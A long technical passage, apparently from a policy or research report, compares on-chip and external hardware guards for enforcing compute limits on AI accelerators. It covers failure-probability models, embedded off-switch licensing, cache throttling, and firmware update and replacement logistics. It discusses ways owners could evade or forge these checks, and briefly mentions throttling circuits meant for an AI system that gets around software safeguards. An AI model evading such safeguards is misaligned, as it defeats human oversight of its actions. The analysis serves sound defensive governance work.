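Suppose the failures are independent. The built-in design works only if both the root of trust and the policy engine hold, so it fails with chance

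1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

The external design, in arrangement B, needs the root of trust, the connection and the guard to hold. It fails with chance

1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *g*).

The factor (1 − *a*) appears in both, so it cancels in the comparison. The external design is safer only if

1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *g*) < *e*.

When *b* and *g* are small, the left side is roughly *b* + *g*, so the chance that either the guard or its connection fails must be lower than the chance that the built-in engine fails.

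The table uses *a* = 0.10, *e* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.03.

| Chance that the connection fails (*b*) | Built-in design fails | External design fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.144 |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.214 |

The external design is safer if its connection is well protected, but less safe if the connection is weak. The two designs are equally safe when *b* is about 0.07.

The root of trust doesn't affect which design is safer, but it affects how much safer that design is. If *a* were 0.50 and *b* were 0.02, the built-in design would have a 0.55 chance of failing and the external design a 0.525 chance. A verifier with a chip that weak should worry about the root of trust before deciding where to put the guard.

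The external design does better in the first row because the example assumes a failure chance of 0.10 for the built-in engine and only 0.03 for the guard. Petrie and Aarne offer some support for this gap, arguing that a dedicated guard can be smaller and simpler than a full accelerator system, and that its maker can publish the design without revealing trade secrets. But they also suggest putting a dedicated, open-source guard block on the accelerator die. If that block were as reliable as the external guard, *e* would also be 0.03, and any risk from the exposed connection would make the external design worse. This argument is better for the sceptic than the original one because it doesn't assume that trust in one rule extends to everything.

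The cancellation also assumes that *a* is the same in both designs. If the designer put most of the encrypted-only rule into fixed circuits, fewer attacks on the firmware would defeat the rule. Lowering *a* to 0.05 for the external design alone would bring its failure chance to 0.171 even with the weak connection, below the built-in design's 0.19.

The formula for arrangement A does not include *a*. If *c* is the chance that the enclosure fails, the design fails with chance 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*), which is 0.127 when *c* is 0.10. Arrangement A stays safer than the built-in design until *c* reaches about 0.165. Against a state, *c* could be much higher, because Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best existing enclosures.

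### When failures are linked

In practice, the built-in policy engine and the root of trust are unlikely to fail independently, because they would often come from the same maker and one attack could break both. This overlap lowers the built-in design's chance of failure, since either failure alone defeats it and a second on the same chip does no further harm. If half of the engine's failures occurred on chips whose root of trust had also failed, the built-in design's chance of failure would drop from 0.19 to 0.15, almost level with the external design's 0.144. If all of them did, it would drop to 0.10, and the external guard would only add risk.

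Whether the external processor is redundant therefore depends on how often the policy engine would fail while the root of trust held. The difficulties with counting operations suggest that such failures wouldn't be rare, at least in early versions, because an owner could exploit an error in the counting rules without compromising the root of trust. They would be rare if most attacks went through secure boot or firmware signing.

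Failures can also be linked across chips, because a bug in the policy firmware would be present on every chip that runs it. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state that found such a bug might develop a way to exploit it across its whole fleet, whereas a physical attack takes time and equipment for each device. Suppose a state has 10,000 chips and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 chips will fail. If they all depend on one possible bug, there is a 90% chance that none will fail and a 10% chance that all will. The average is the same, but the second case could be far more dangerous for a limit on total training compute. A 10% risk in shared firmware may therefore be worse than a 10% risk in the wiring, even though the two count equally in the model.

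A few compromised chips can be enough to defeat a cluster cap. In data-parallel training, groups of chips process different data and regularly average their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model. Only the averages have to pass between groups. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised chips could carry these averages between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If each of 100 chips had an independent 2% chance of a failed connection, the chance of at least one failure would be about 87%. This problem affects any design that an owner can defeat one chip at a time, including a built-in guard.

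### Using both guards

A verifier could require both guards and let either one block forbidden work, so the owner would have to defeat both. The redundancy argument is based on treating the guards as alternatives.

In arrangement B, both guards would still depend on the accelerator's root of trust. If the root of trust held, the policy would fail only when the built-in engine failed and the external guard or its connection also failed. With the same numbers, the overall failure chance would be about 0.104 for the strong connection and 0.111 for the weak one. Both are better than either guard alone because the second guard protects against mistakes in the first, but neither can go below 0.10, the chance that the root of trust fails.

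Combining a built-in guard with arrangement A would do more, because the external guard would no longer depend on the accelerator. With *c* at 0.10, the external part has a 0.127 chance of failing and the built-in part a 0.19 chance. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.127 × 0.19, or about 0.024.

Linked failures weaken the combined design, though not the built-in design alone. A laboratory that can extract keys from a chip may also be good at opening enclosures. If the external part failed half the time when the built-in part had failed, the chance of both failing would rise from 0.024 to 0.095. To get the full benefit, a verifier should look for guards with different makers and different physical weaknesses.

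Baker and colleagues argue more broadly for combining on-chip and external checks. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, including security features on the AI chip and separate network taps. A full version of either could verify compliance by itself, and together they would cover each other's weak points. On-chip features give the fullest view of what a chip is doing but may depend on untrusted suppliers. Taps could be fitted to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around them. Baker and colleagues expect an owner to be able to get around both layers until substantial further research is done.

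They also note that researchers are largely unsure how to combine such mechanisms without creating new vulnerabilities. Link encryption could create one. A tap needs the session keys to read encrypted traffic, and if the accelerator supplies them, the owner may be able to make it supply the wrong ones. Having the guard generate the keys would prevent this, but the owner could still encrypt the data separately before sending it. The tap could flag traffic it couldn't decode, but that wouldn't show what the chips were doing.

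A second guard is also another component that could block legitimate work, by mistake or through sabotage. Petrie and Aarne consider three guard processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and decide by a two-thirds vote. If each had an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance of at least two failing would be about 0.3%. In arrangement B with the strong connection, however, this would lower the overall chance of failure only from 14.4% to about 12%, because the vote doesn't protect against a failure in the root of trust or the connection.

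## What can a guard built into the chip or package do that an external one cannot?

A built-in guard can read data that never reaches a link, and it can stop or slow particular circuits while the rest of the chip keeps running. It is also harder to detach, because an attacker would have to cut into the silicon. The extent of these advantages depends on where in the package the guard sits.

### Four places for a guard

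One option is a dedicated block, a small area of the accelerator die with its own processor, memory and keys. Wires could connect it to the memory controllers, the instruction queue and the link circuits, so it could read or hold back anything that passes through them. Petrie and Aarne expect that an attacker would need advanced tools to interfere with it, such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rebuilds circuits at microscopic scale. The factory also makes the block with the rest of the die, so it is harder to divert accelerators before the guard goes in.

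The designer could go further and spread the guard's functions throughout the accelerator. This would make the guard harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder for outsiders to examine and harder to reuse in other chips. The self-contained, open-source block that Petrie and Aarne suggest would avoid these drawbacks. They estimate that designing one would take 10 to 40 person-years, perhaps starting from an existing root of trust such as OpenTitan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 governance mechanisms by readiness and puts on-chip counting of operations in the third of four grades, which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

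The guard could also be a chiplet beside the accelerator die. It could access only data routed through it. If it sat between the die and the memory, for example, it could read everything the accelerator stores and block requests, but it couldn't observe calculations inside the die. Space next to the die is scarce, and the layout there affects memory latency. A chiplet could use the same open-source design as the on-die block, so the two options are about equally mature.

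A third place for a guard is the high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix, two of its main manufacturers, are trying to add processors to it so that it can do some calculations without moving the data. A guard there could read and take snapshots of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. It could also block access to the memory, because it would be part of the data path. It would miss values that the accelerator produces and uses only inside its own die. All leading accelerators depend on this memory, so one guard design could serve many of them. In April 2025, however, Petrie and Aarne wrote that high-bandwidth memory had little or no programmable computing power.

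The quickest built-in option is new firmware for the small processors already in chips such as Nvidia's. This firmware could read the performance counters, which engineers normally use to debug programs and find what slows them down. According to Ansari, the counters on an H100 cover floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe.

Firmware could also stop the chip from accepting work, or slow it down. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research institute, in which a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its computing speed. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent that keeps some processor features locked until the customer has a licence. The hardware for this exists, but its security would depend on secure boot and on whoever signs the firmware.

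### Embedded off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single guard with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the accelerator die. Each one controls a minor but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as an addition or a routing decision. A block might send a data packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. It does this job only while it has permission, which it checks for itself:

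1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the logic it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it out of the chip, probably through the owner, to whoever authorises use. That could be a domestic regulator or a group of states.
3. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key. The signed result is a licence, which is valid only for that nonce.
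4. The owner returns the licence to the chip, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits.
5. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
6. Each operation that the block performs subtracts one from the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops until it receives another licence.

For example, a block that routes a billion packets a second would need an allowance of about 8.6 × 10¹³ packets to run for a day.

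The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips, and two licences per block per day, the authoriser would issue about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one would still be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including the on-chip circuits that carry nonces and licences. An attacker who controls those circuits can delay a licence but can't forge one. The block stores only a public key, so scanning the chip reveals no secrets.

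The blocks need very little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates, and Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks, that makes

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The share of the die's area would be about the same if the blocks were as densely packed as everything else. The greater burden is probably fitting thousands of extra circuits into a layout that engineers have already tuned closely for speed.

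Suppose an attacker can bypass any one block without damaging the logic beside it 99.9% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all 10,000 cleanly is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. This would be a very strong defence if one broken block made the chip useless. But the same attacker would break only about ten blocks on average, and a chip that could work around ten faults would still be usable. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must get past every block, and in another that the majority would be enough. The strength of the protection therefore depends on whether the blocks control logic that the whole chip needs. An attacker could also try to run a job using only circuits that no block controls, so Petrie wants several blocks on every path for computing or routing data.

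Repeating one circuit thousands of times protects against physical attacks, because an attacker has to defeat each copy separately. It doesn't protect against a design mistake, which every copy would share, or against theft of the authoriser's private key, which would unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips.

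To guard against design mistakes, a chip could contain several kinds of block. One kind would replace the random nonce with a counter stored in antifuses, the one-time switches that flexHEG designs also use to disable a chip. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. Another kind would use AES encryption with a secret key shared with the authoriser. This would protect against quantum computers that could break today's public-key signatures, but it would leave a secret on the chip.

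The most unusual kind uses no cryptography. The maker stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce specifies 50 of the bits, and a licence is valid if it contains their values. After about 100 licences, the owner may have seen 5,000 of the bits, or half the secret. An owner trying to forge the next licence would know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which could take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second.

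That estimate assumes that the nonce stays the same after a wrong guess. If the block issued a new nonce each time, some nonces would select mostly bits that the owner already knew. Each attempt would then succeed with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, and a forgery would take about three weeks on average. The owner would still have to do this separately for each block.

Restarts would be a practical problem because the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. Any interruption that cut the power would require new licences for the affected chips. Each round of licensing also sends data out of the chip, which may worry owners who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet. Petrie puts the amount at about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces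 of 16 bytes would take 160 kilobytes.

An off-switch collects much less information about the chip's work than the guards described above. Each block counts only its own operations. The count doesn't show whether the chip is training a model or which chips are at the other end of a link, so someone else has to decide whether the chip should get its next licence. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or jobs as future work.

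However, the blocks have one advantage over the encrypted-only rule as existing chips would enforce it. They don't depend on secure boot or signed firmware, so the chip's maker can't remove them later with an update. If a designer put some of them in the link circuits, an accelerator's links would stay shut until an authoriser approved their use. The accelerator would still need encryption circuits to control which chips it exchanged data with once the links were open.

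The scheme exists only as a design, and it is meant mainly to counter a secret billion-dollar project by a non-state group. Defending against a state that has the chips in its own laboratories is a more ambitious goal, partly because the state may have helped to design or manufacture them.

### Slowing a chip down

A built-in guard could also slow a chip without stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict an accelerator's on-die memory while it runs. The circuits are mainly intended for cases where an AI system might get around software safeguards, but they could also enforce rules against a chip's owner.

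The simulated chip was an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, running the matrix multiplications that language models use to answer prompts. The chip processes the whole prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one piece at a time (decode). The two stages place different demands on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all of the chip's processing units share.

When Ma and Forzani reduced the cache to an eighth of its capacity, prefill slowed by 80% and decode hardly changed. When they instead made the cache eight times slower to respond, decode slowed by 80% and prefill hardly changed. A guard could therefore slow either stage while barely affecting the other. Lowering the clock speed of the chip's internal network slowed prefill even more, but it would also slow other work on the chip.

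The extra circuitry is small, with fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit storage elements). The chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion cycles a second.

An external guard can't restrict the cache. It could throttle the accelerator's power, which would slow everything the accelerator does, or limit the accelerator's links. But when a model fits on one accelerator, only the prompt and the answer need to cross the link, so even a very slow link would hardly affect the model.

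These results come from simulations of selected inference tasks, so they don't show how well the method would slow training. Ma and Forzani also assume that even an attacker who has the chip can't alter its circuits, which is too optimistic when the attacker is a state.

Something must also trigger the slowdown. The paper considers a detector on the chip, which would require a much better understanding of how AI models work internally, or a signed order from an outside authority. In chip governance, an expiring licence to run at full speed would work better than an order, because the owner could block the order.

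### What each position can see

The table compares built-in positions with three external ones.

| Where the guard sits | What it can read | What it misses or has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Server-management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory over PCIe | Main data path, so an owner may be able to feed it false readings |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory over PCIe | NVLink traffic and calculations inside the accelerator |
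| Interlock on every external link | All data and instructions entering or leaving | Intermediate results and work whose results never leave |
| High-bandwidth memory | Weights, gradients and other stored data | Values that stay inside the accelerator die |
| Block or existing processor on the die | Memory, instructions and counters, if the designer connects them | Activity on other chips, except through signed reports |
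| Embedded off-switch | Its own remaining allowance | What the chip is computing |

Even with a guard on every link, external guards can miss computation whose results never leave an accelerator. Suppose a developer uses an accelerator to generate 1,000 worked solutions to a problem, keeps the best one and sends it to another accelerator for training. A guard on the link would detect one short message, while a guard on the die could count every attempt. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that their method for counting operations across a cluster may omit work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts at this kind of solution. An external guard could still detect unexplained power use, but it would have to infer the cause.

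Nvidia allows other devices to read its accelerators' memory directly over PCIe, so an external guard on the network card could inspect a model's weights while the accelerator is working on them. But an H100's memory connection is about 23 times as fast as PCIe, so the accelerator can overwrite data much faster than the guard can copy it out. The data also passes through several components on its way to the guard, and a skilled attacker might falsify it at any of them.

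Confidential computing makes it harder for an external guard to read an accelerator's memory. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Nvidia's version blocked memory reads by outside devices, and they thought Nvidia might have to change this. A verifier who relied on the accelerator's own encryption might therefore leave an external guard unable to read the memory it needs.

A guard on the die also needs to record much less than an external one, because it can log instructions instead of link traffic. An accelerator receives its work as small programs called kernels. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it may run about 10 kernels a second and that each takes about a kilobyte to describe, so the log would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second. A device that saves all the traffic on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so in practice it could keep only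 a sample. Instruction logs do become unwieldy in a large cluster. 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte a second, so the guards would have to summarise the logs along the way.

In a study of verification for RAND, Baker and colleagues draw the same contrast more generally. On-chip checks offer "maximal transparency" into what a chip is computing, whereas external devices have to infer it "from the outside", which leaves room for error and evasion. One of their examples is estimating how much work a chip has done. An AI chip may use less than 1% of its theoretical speed or around 90%, depending on the workload and how engineers set it up, so an inspector who knows only how many hours it ran can't tell how many operations it performed. Power measurements help, but the energy needed per operation also varies. Baker and colleagues conclude that external checks are best suited to agreements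 that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

They also sketch how firmware on the chip could use its better view. When loading a job, the owner must declare whether it is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the model's weights and data. The firmware compares this declaration with the code and with how the data moves, then signs a certificate describing the job. A tamper-resistant count of all certificates would show if the owner had withheld one. But an owner can disguise a job, for example by hiding the weights of a forbidden model in harmless-looking output. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to check a job reliably despite such disguises.

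On-chip checks, however, rely on evidence from the chip being checked, and the chip's maker has commercial reasons to put speed before security. An external interlock has access to less information but doesn't rely on the accelerator's firmware.

Built-in guards don't remove the need for link encryption either. An owner could build a cluster that mixes guarded accelerators with others that lack the required firmware, and the unguarded chips could exchange data without recording it. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip demand a signed certificate from the chips it connects to, and perhaps use encryption to make sure nobody swaps those chips afterwards. Arrangement B already requires the accelerator to make largely the same checks.

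### What the links carry

The amount of data on a link limits what an external guard can do there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes 75 operations per byte. About 50 of these are for AES-256, which puts data through 14 rounds of four simple steps, and about 25 are for the authentication tag. The table applies this estimate to each of the H100's connections.

| H100 connection | Data per second | Operations per second to encrypt it | Share of the H100's computing speed |
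|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | About 3,000 GB | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | About 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB | 6.8 × 10¹³ | About 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB | 9.6 × 10¹² | About 0.5% |

(The formula that Petrie and Aarne print for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory figure of 3,000 gigabytes, which would give 11%. Their stated result of 0.5% is correct for 128.)

An external guard can't watch the traffic to memory, because the memory and the accelerator die share a package. NVLink traffic is hard to guard externally because it is so fast. The encryption circuits in modern network cards handle up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. A guard would need the equivalent of nine such cards to encrypt everything that an H100 can send over NVLink, but fewer than two for PCIe. Baker and colleagues add that a device that taps NVLink would require changes to Nvidia's proprietary technology. For these reasons,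 the more practical external designs sit at the network card.

Encryption takes about the same resources whether the guard or the accelerator does it. Delay need not be a problem in either case, because AES-GCM can generate its pseudo-random bits before the data arrives. The circuit then only has to combine them with the data, and it can send the authentication tag a little later.

The accelerator's advantage is that it already moves the data at full speed. Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guard control of the encryption circuits and access to a buffer, a small temporary store on the data path. The guard could then sample the traffic and decide who received keys, while the accelerator handled the rest. Inside the package, a designer could do the same for memory traffic. If the enclosure protects the whole package, that traffic never leaves the protected area, so encrypting it is unnecessary,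 as is the 11%.

### Blocks, an enclosed guard or existing counters

Ansari compares three ways to count an accelerator's operations and recommends using two of them at different stages.

The first is Petrie's distributed blocks. Ansari considers their redundancy a strength but objects that they are physically exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. This objection is fairly weak, because a secure enclosure could surround a chip with embedded blocks just as it could any other, and Petrie lists this among the possible defences. A more serious limitation is that the blocks count down an allowance and don't report what the chip has done, so they are better at limiting the chip's use than at measuring it.

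The second is the flexHEG design, with one guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This design is easier to protect physically, but everything depends on that one processor. Ansari also says that the published literature hasn't addressed the performance loss from passing all of the chip's traffic through it. The encryption estimate above covers part of that loss, but nobody appears to have measured all of it on a working system.

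The third uses accelerators' existing performance counters, with added logic to enforce a limit set by a licence. This is the cheapest option, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined owner. The counters were designed for debugging, and firmware can access them.

Ansari recommends combining the second and third. Within one country, regulators would start with the counters, because cloud companies are likely to cooperate. Rival states would use enclosed guards to check each other. This makes sense because staff might report a cloud company that tampers with its own counters, whereas a state can organise tampering on a large scale and in secret.

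The recommendation leaves out the distributed blocks. These blocks would make an accelerator much less useful to an owner who removed it from its enclosure, because it would still need licences, which the authoriser could issue only after receiving a signed report from the guard. Without its guard, the accelerator would soon run out of allowance, and the verifier wouldn't have to trust the accelerator's firmware to enforce this. However, the guard could no longer act alone, because every chip would need regular approval from outside.

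## Which is easier to install, update and replace?

The sceptic grants that an external guard would be easier to update. Updating could mean changing the rules, the firmware or who may approve changes, or replacing faulty hardware. A built-in guard can accept new rules and firmware about as easily as an external one, and its designer can plan for new approvers. Faulty hardware is harder to replace in a built-in guard, because nobody can swap out part of a die.

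### New rules and new firmware

A new rule may change only a number. If governments lower a cluster cap from 1,000 accelerators to 500, the guard can keep the same code and needs only a signed file with the new limit. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing the limit within an agreed range could take fewer signatures than replacing the firmware. A processor on the accelerator die can read the file as easily as one on a network card.

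Fixing a bug or adding a new kind of rule requires new firmware. Either kind of guard can accept updates safely if it checks their signatures and has rollback protection, and AI chips already have some of these protections. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that Nvidia's H100 appears to have rollback protection, though probably not strong enough to resist a state.

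*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes building a security module into every high-end AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware is valid and up to date. If researchers found a flaw, owners would have to install the patch to keep using their chips. CNAS expects physical security to be the main difficulty, because leading chips already have much of the other functionality needed.

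An external guard still has a small advantage in routine upkeep. If a built-in guard runs on a processor that also manages the accelerator, the maker has to test that each change to the guard doesn't disrupt the accelerator's normal functions. Giving the guard its own dedicated block on the die would largely avoid this.

### New signatories

Suppose five governments control a guard and any three can approve an update. Petrie and Aarne give code for checking the approvals. The guard first computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then ignores any signatures from parties not on its list and any repeats from the same party, checks the rest against its stored public keys, and accepts the firmware once it has three valid signatures.

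An update can change the list of signatories, so three governments could sign one that removes the other two. Requiring more signatures for changes to the list than for ordinary updates could prevent this. But if all five had to sign, any government could veto its own removal.

The same code could run on the accelerator die, but the chip's maker could still use its signing key to replace that code. For example, Nvidia could sign firmware that requires three governments to approve all later changes, but secure boot would still accept Nvidia's key, so Nvidia could later sign a version without that requirement. Transferring control over updates completely would require circuitry that permanently revokes the maker's key and recognises new ones, which the designer would have to include before manufacture.

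The designer would also have to separate the guard's firmware from the rest of the chip's firmware, or Nvidia would need three governments' signatures to fix an ordinary power management fault. An external guard already has its own firmware, but if it leaves the factory with one permanent key, it has the same problem with transferring authority to new signatories.

### Faulty hardware

An update can't change start-up code in read-only memory or a circuit that leaks a key. Later firmware can sometimes work around a fault in either, but if the fault is in the code that checks the firmware, an attacker can take control before the workaround loads.

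An operator can swap out an external part. Petrie and Aarne suggest the plug-in server-management module as one possible location for a guard, and point out that data centres can fix a security fault in the module without replacing the motherboard. A serious hardware flaw in a built-in guard could mean replacing the accelerator, which Baker and colleagues list among the main disadvantages of relying on features built into AI chips.

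The cost could be very large. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world. Replacing 4 million H100s at an assumed price of $30,000 each would cost

4,000,000 × $30,000 = $120 billion.

The extra cost would be lower if the owners were about to buy new chips anyway, but factories would still have to make 4 million replacements. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne suggest a guard should normally add 1–2% to an AI developer's costs, or 5% if regulations require it. Five per cent of the H100's price is $1,500, or $6 billion for 4 million chips. This is a rough limit on what developers might accept, and the guard's actual price could be higher or lower.

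The $120 billion comparison favours the external guard only when the fault is in the guard. In arrangement B, the accelerator enforces the encrypted-only rule, so a flaw in the circuits that reject unencrypted data could also require a new accelerator. With the external design, fewer faults could lead to this bill, but the risk remains.

In arrangement A, faults in the accelerator matter much less, but the guard is harder to reach. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open after sealing. If opening it disables the accelerator, replacing a $1,500 guard could destroy a $30,000 chip. A designer could include an authorised way to open the enclosure, but attackers would then try to use it.

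An external guard may also need replacing even if it still works. An interlock has to keep up with the data path, so Petrie and Aarne expect it may need upgrading as accelerators get faster.

### Letting in a new guard

When a technician replaces a guard in arrangement B, the accelerator has to start accepting session keys from a part it has never dealt with. To avoid the risk of accepting any certified guard, the replacement could work as follows:

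1. The accelerator sends the new guard a random number, and the guard signs it to prove its identity.
2. The governing parties sign a statement that this guard replaces the old one on this particular accelerator.
3. The accelerator checks both signatures, stores the new guard's public key and deletes the old one.
4. The accelerator raises the minimum guard version that it will accept.

Step 2 stops the owner from attaching a guard taken from another machine. Step 4 stops the owner from reinstalling the faulty guard, much as rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling old firmware. But the procedure would also let anyone who stole enough of the governing parties' keys authorise a fake guard for any accelerator, and a mistake in the accelerator's checking circuits would be permanent.

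The replacement work could also provide cover for tampering, so Petrie and Aarne's plan for a secure enclosure includes maintenance procedures designed to stop an owner from disguising an attack as a repair. At ten minutes each, 4 million replacements would take about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 300 people, plus the inspectors watching them. The labor would be cheap compared with $120 billion, but many faulty guards would stay in use while the work went on.

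### How long each route would take

Published estimates of how long these designs would take measure different things, so the shortest figure isn't necessarily the fastest design.

| Estimate | Time | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne, guard designed into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years | 1–4 years to change all leading designs, then 2.7–3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier |
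| Petrie and Aarne, firmware or an added guard | 2–4 years | Development and deployment, if integration is straightforward |
| Scher and Thiergart, guard and enclosure added beside existing chips | About 2–3 years | 1–2 years of development, then about a year of mass production and installation |
| Scher and Thiergart, main flexHEG design | 2–5 years | Design and implementation, given strong political support |
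| CNAS, security features for AI chips | 1.5–4 years | Technical work by leading firms, mainly on physical security |

In Petrie and Aarne's longest estimate, guarded chips would displace unguarded ones between about mid-2030 and late 2034 if accelerator makers began work in late 2026. The estimate covers guards on the accelerator's circuit board as well as on the die, so an external guard designed into the board could take as long as a built-in one. The faster options avoid redesigning the accelerator, and they include firmware for processors already on the die.

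Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to three years covers only proving where a chip is, and it depends on inspectors finding the existing chips and getting physical access to them. For all of their estimates, they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures.

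The CNAS figure doesn't include the time needed for new chips to replace old ones. Ansari's 2026 survey cites the same CNAS report for another four years of deployment and gives a total of "6 to 8+ years", although the two figures add up to 5.5 to 8 years. The survey repeats the older estimate and still places flexHEG-based verification in early-stage research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also rates the readiness of monitoring through hardware-enabled mechanisms as low, but rates that of monitoring at the data-centre level as high.

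Much of the development work is the same whether the guard is on a separate card or built into the chip. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for a third-party project total 42 to 82 person-years for basic guarantees. Of these, 28 would go on software that records what the accelerators compute and checks it against the rules. A built-in guard could reuse that software, so starting with a network card could also shorten the path to an on-die version.

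Older chips can be "displaced" while still in use, because new chips shrink their share of total computing power. Epoch AI, the research institute whose data Petrie and Aarne use, found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had a guard, the share of computing power without a guard after *t* months would be about 2^(−*t*/10), or 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If doubling took 20 months, the shares would be 33% and 20%.

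The older chips would also not get any slower. At a third of their top eight-bit speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half weeks. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore have to cover old chips long after they became a small share of the total. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a significant fraction of the world's computing power would remain outside any hardware-based scheme during the transition.

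### Retrofitting arrangement B

Arrangement B requires new firmware on an existing accelerator as well as an external guard, because the accelerator also has to follow the encrypted-only rule. Every link the rule covers needs encryption. Nvidia's Hopper chips don't encrypt NVLink, so the new firmware would have to shut it down or have programs on the GPU encrypt the data, which would use computing power. Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink, but Nvidia would still have to write and sign the firmware.

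The owner would then have to install the update. A chip that doesn't yet check for a licence can keep running its old firmware indefinitely, so nothing on the chip can force the first update. Inspectors could check that the owner had installed it, or the maker could install it before selling the chip. CNAS recommends something similar for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, where chips could be shipped with firmware that includes an early form of operating licence.

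If Nvidia were willing to do this, it could also write a guard that runs entirely in firmware. Arrangement B would not be available any sooner, because it would need much of the same work on the accelerator plus an extra part. It might still be worth having for security.

Arrangement A is better suited to retrofitting because the accelerator's firmware can stay as it is. A modified network card and an enclosure around the rack could provide most of what is needed. But data-centre companies would have to cooperate, and Petrie and Aarne note that the largest ones already have their own network hardware and ways of setting up clusters, which would be costly to replace.

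A guard that only takes measurements would be even easier to add. Researchers have built a flexHEG prototype that measures power use. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guard into a spare PCIe slot. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free. But such a guard would be off the main data path and couldn't stop traffic from going around it.

Scher and Thiergart describe a quicker way to limit clusters without a guard. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Ordinary networking equipment would impose the limit, and cameras and visits would confirm that nobody had changed it. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than a year. It would require more physical access than a secure guard would, and it could hamper legitimate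 work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

### Compulsory updates

Owners might not install an update that restricts them. This matters less if a guard only proves compliance, because its signed reports show which rules it checked, and a verifier can reject reports based on outdated rules. A guard that enforces rules needs some way to make the owner update, such as the deadline every three months for installing new firmware in the flexHEG reports.

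Petrie and Aarne show how expiring licences could enforce firmware updates. Each licence has an end date and a minimum firmware version, and the guard stops the accelerator if the date has passed or its firmware is too old. Suppose version 7 has a bug, and on 1 March the governing parties release version 8 and begin issuing licences that require it. An owner who obtained a three-month licence on 28 February could keep using version 7 until late May. If renewals were spread evenly, the average delay would be about six and a half weeks.

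Shorter licences would reduce the delay but create more work for operators. For data centres disconnected from the internet, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Licences could then arrive frequently, but no one could send data out by the same route.

A built-in guard can also enforce updates, as the CNAS module would. An external guard in arrangement B has less power to do so. It can refuse session keys to an accelerator with out-of-date firmware, but an accelerator working alone doesn't need them. To make the owner update, such an accelerator would have to check for a licence itself, which would move another part of the policy onto the chip.

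### The update channel as a weapon

Anyone who obtained enough signing keys could send malicious firmware to every guard. The harm would depend on what the guard can reach. In arrangement A, the guard handles unencrypted data and could leak it. A guard on the die might be able to read the accelerator's memory. In arrangement B, a guard that generates session keys could pass them to someone tapping the cables.

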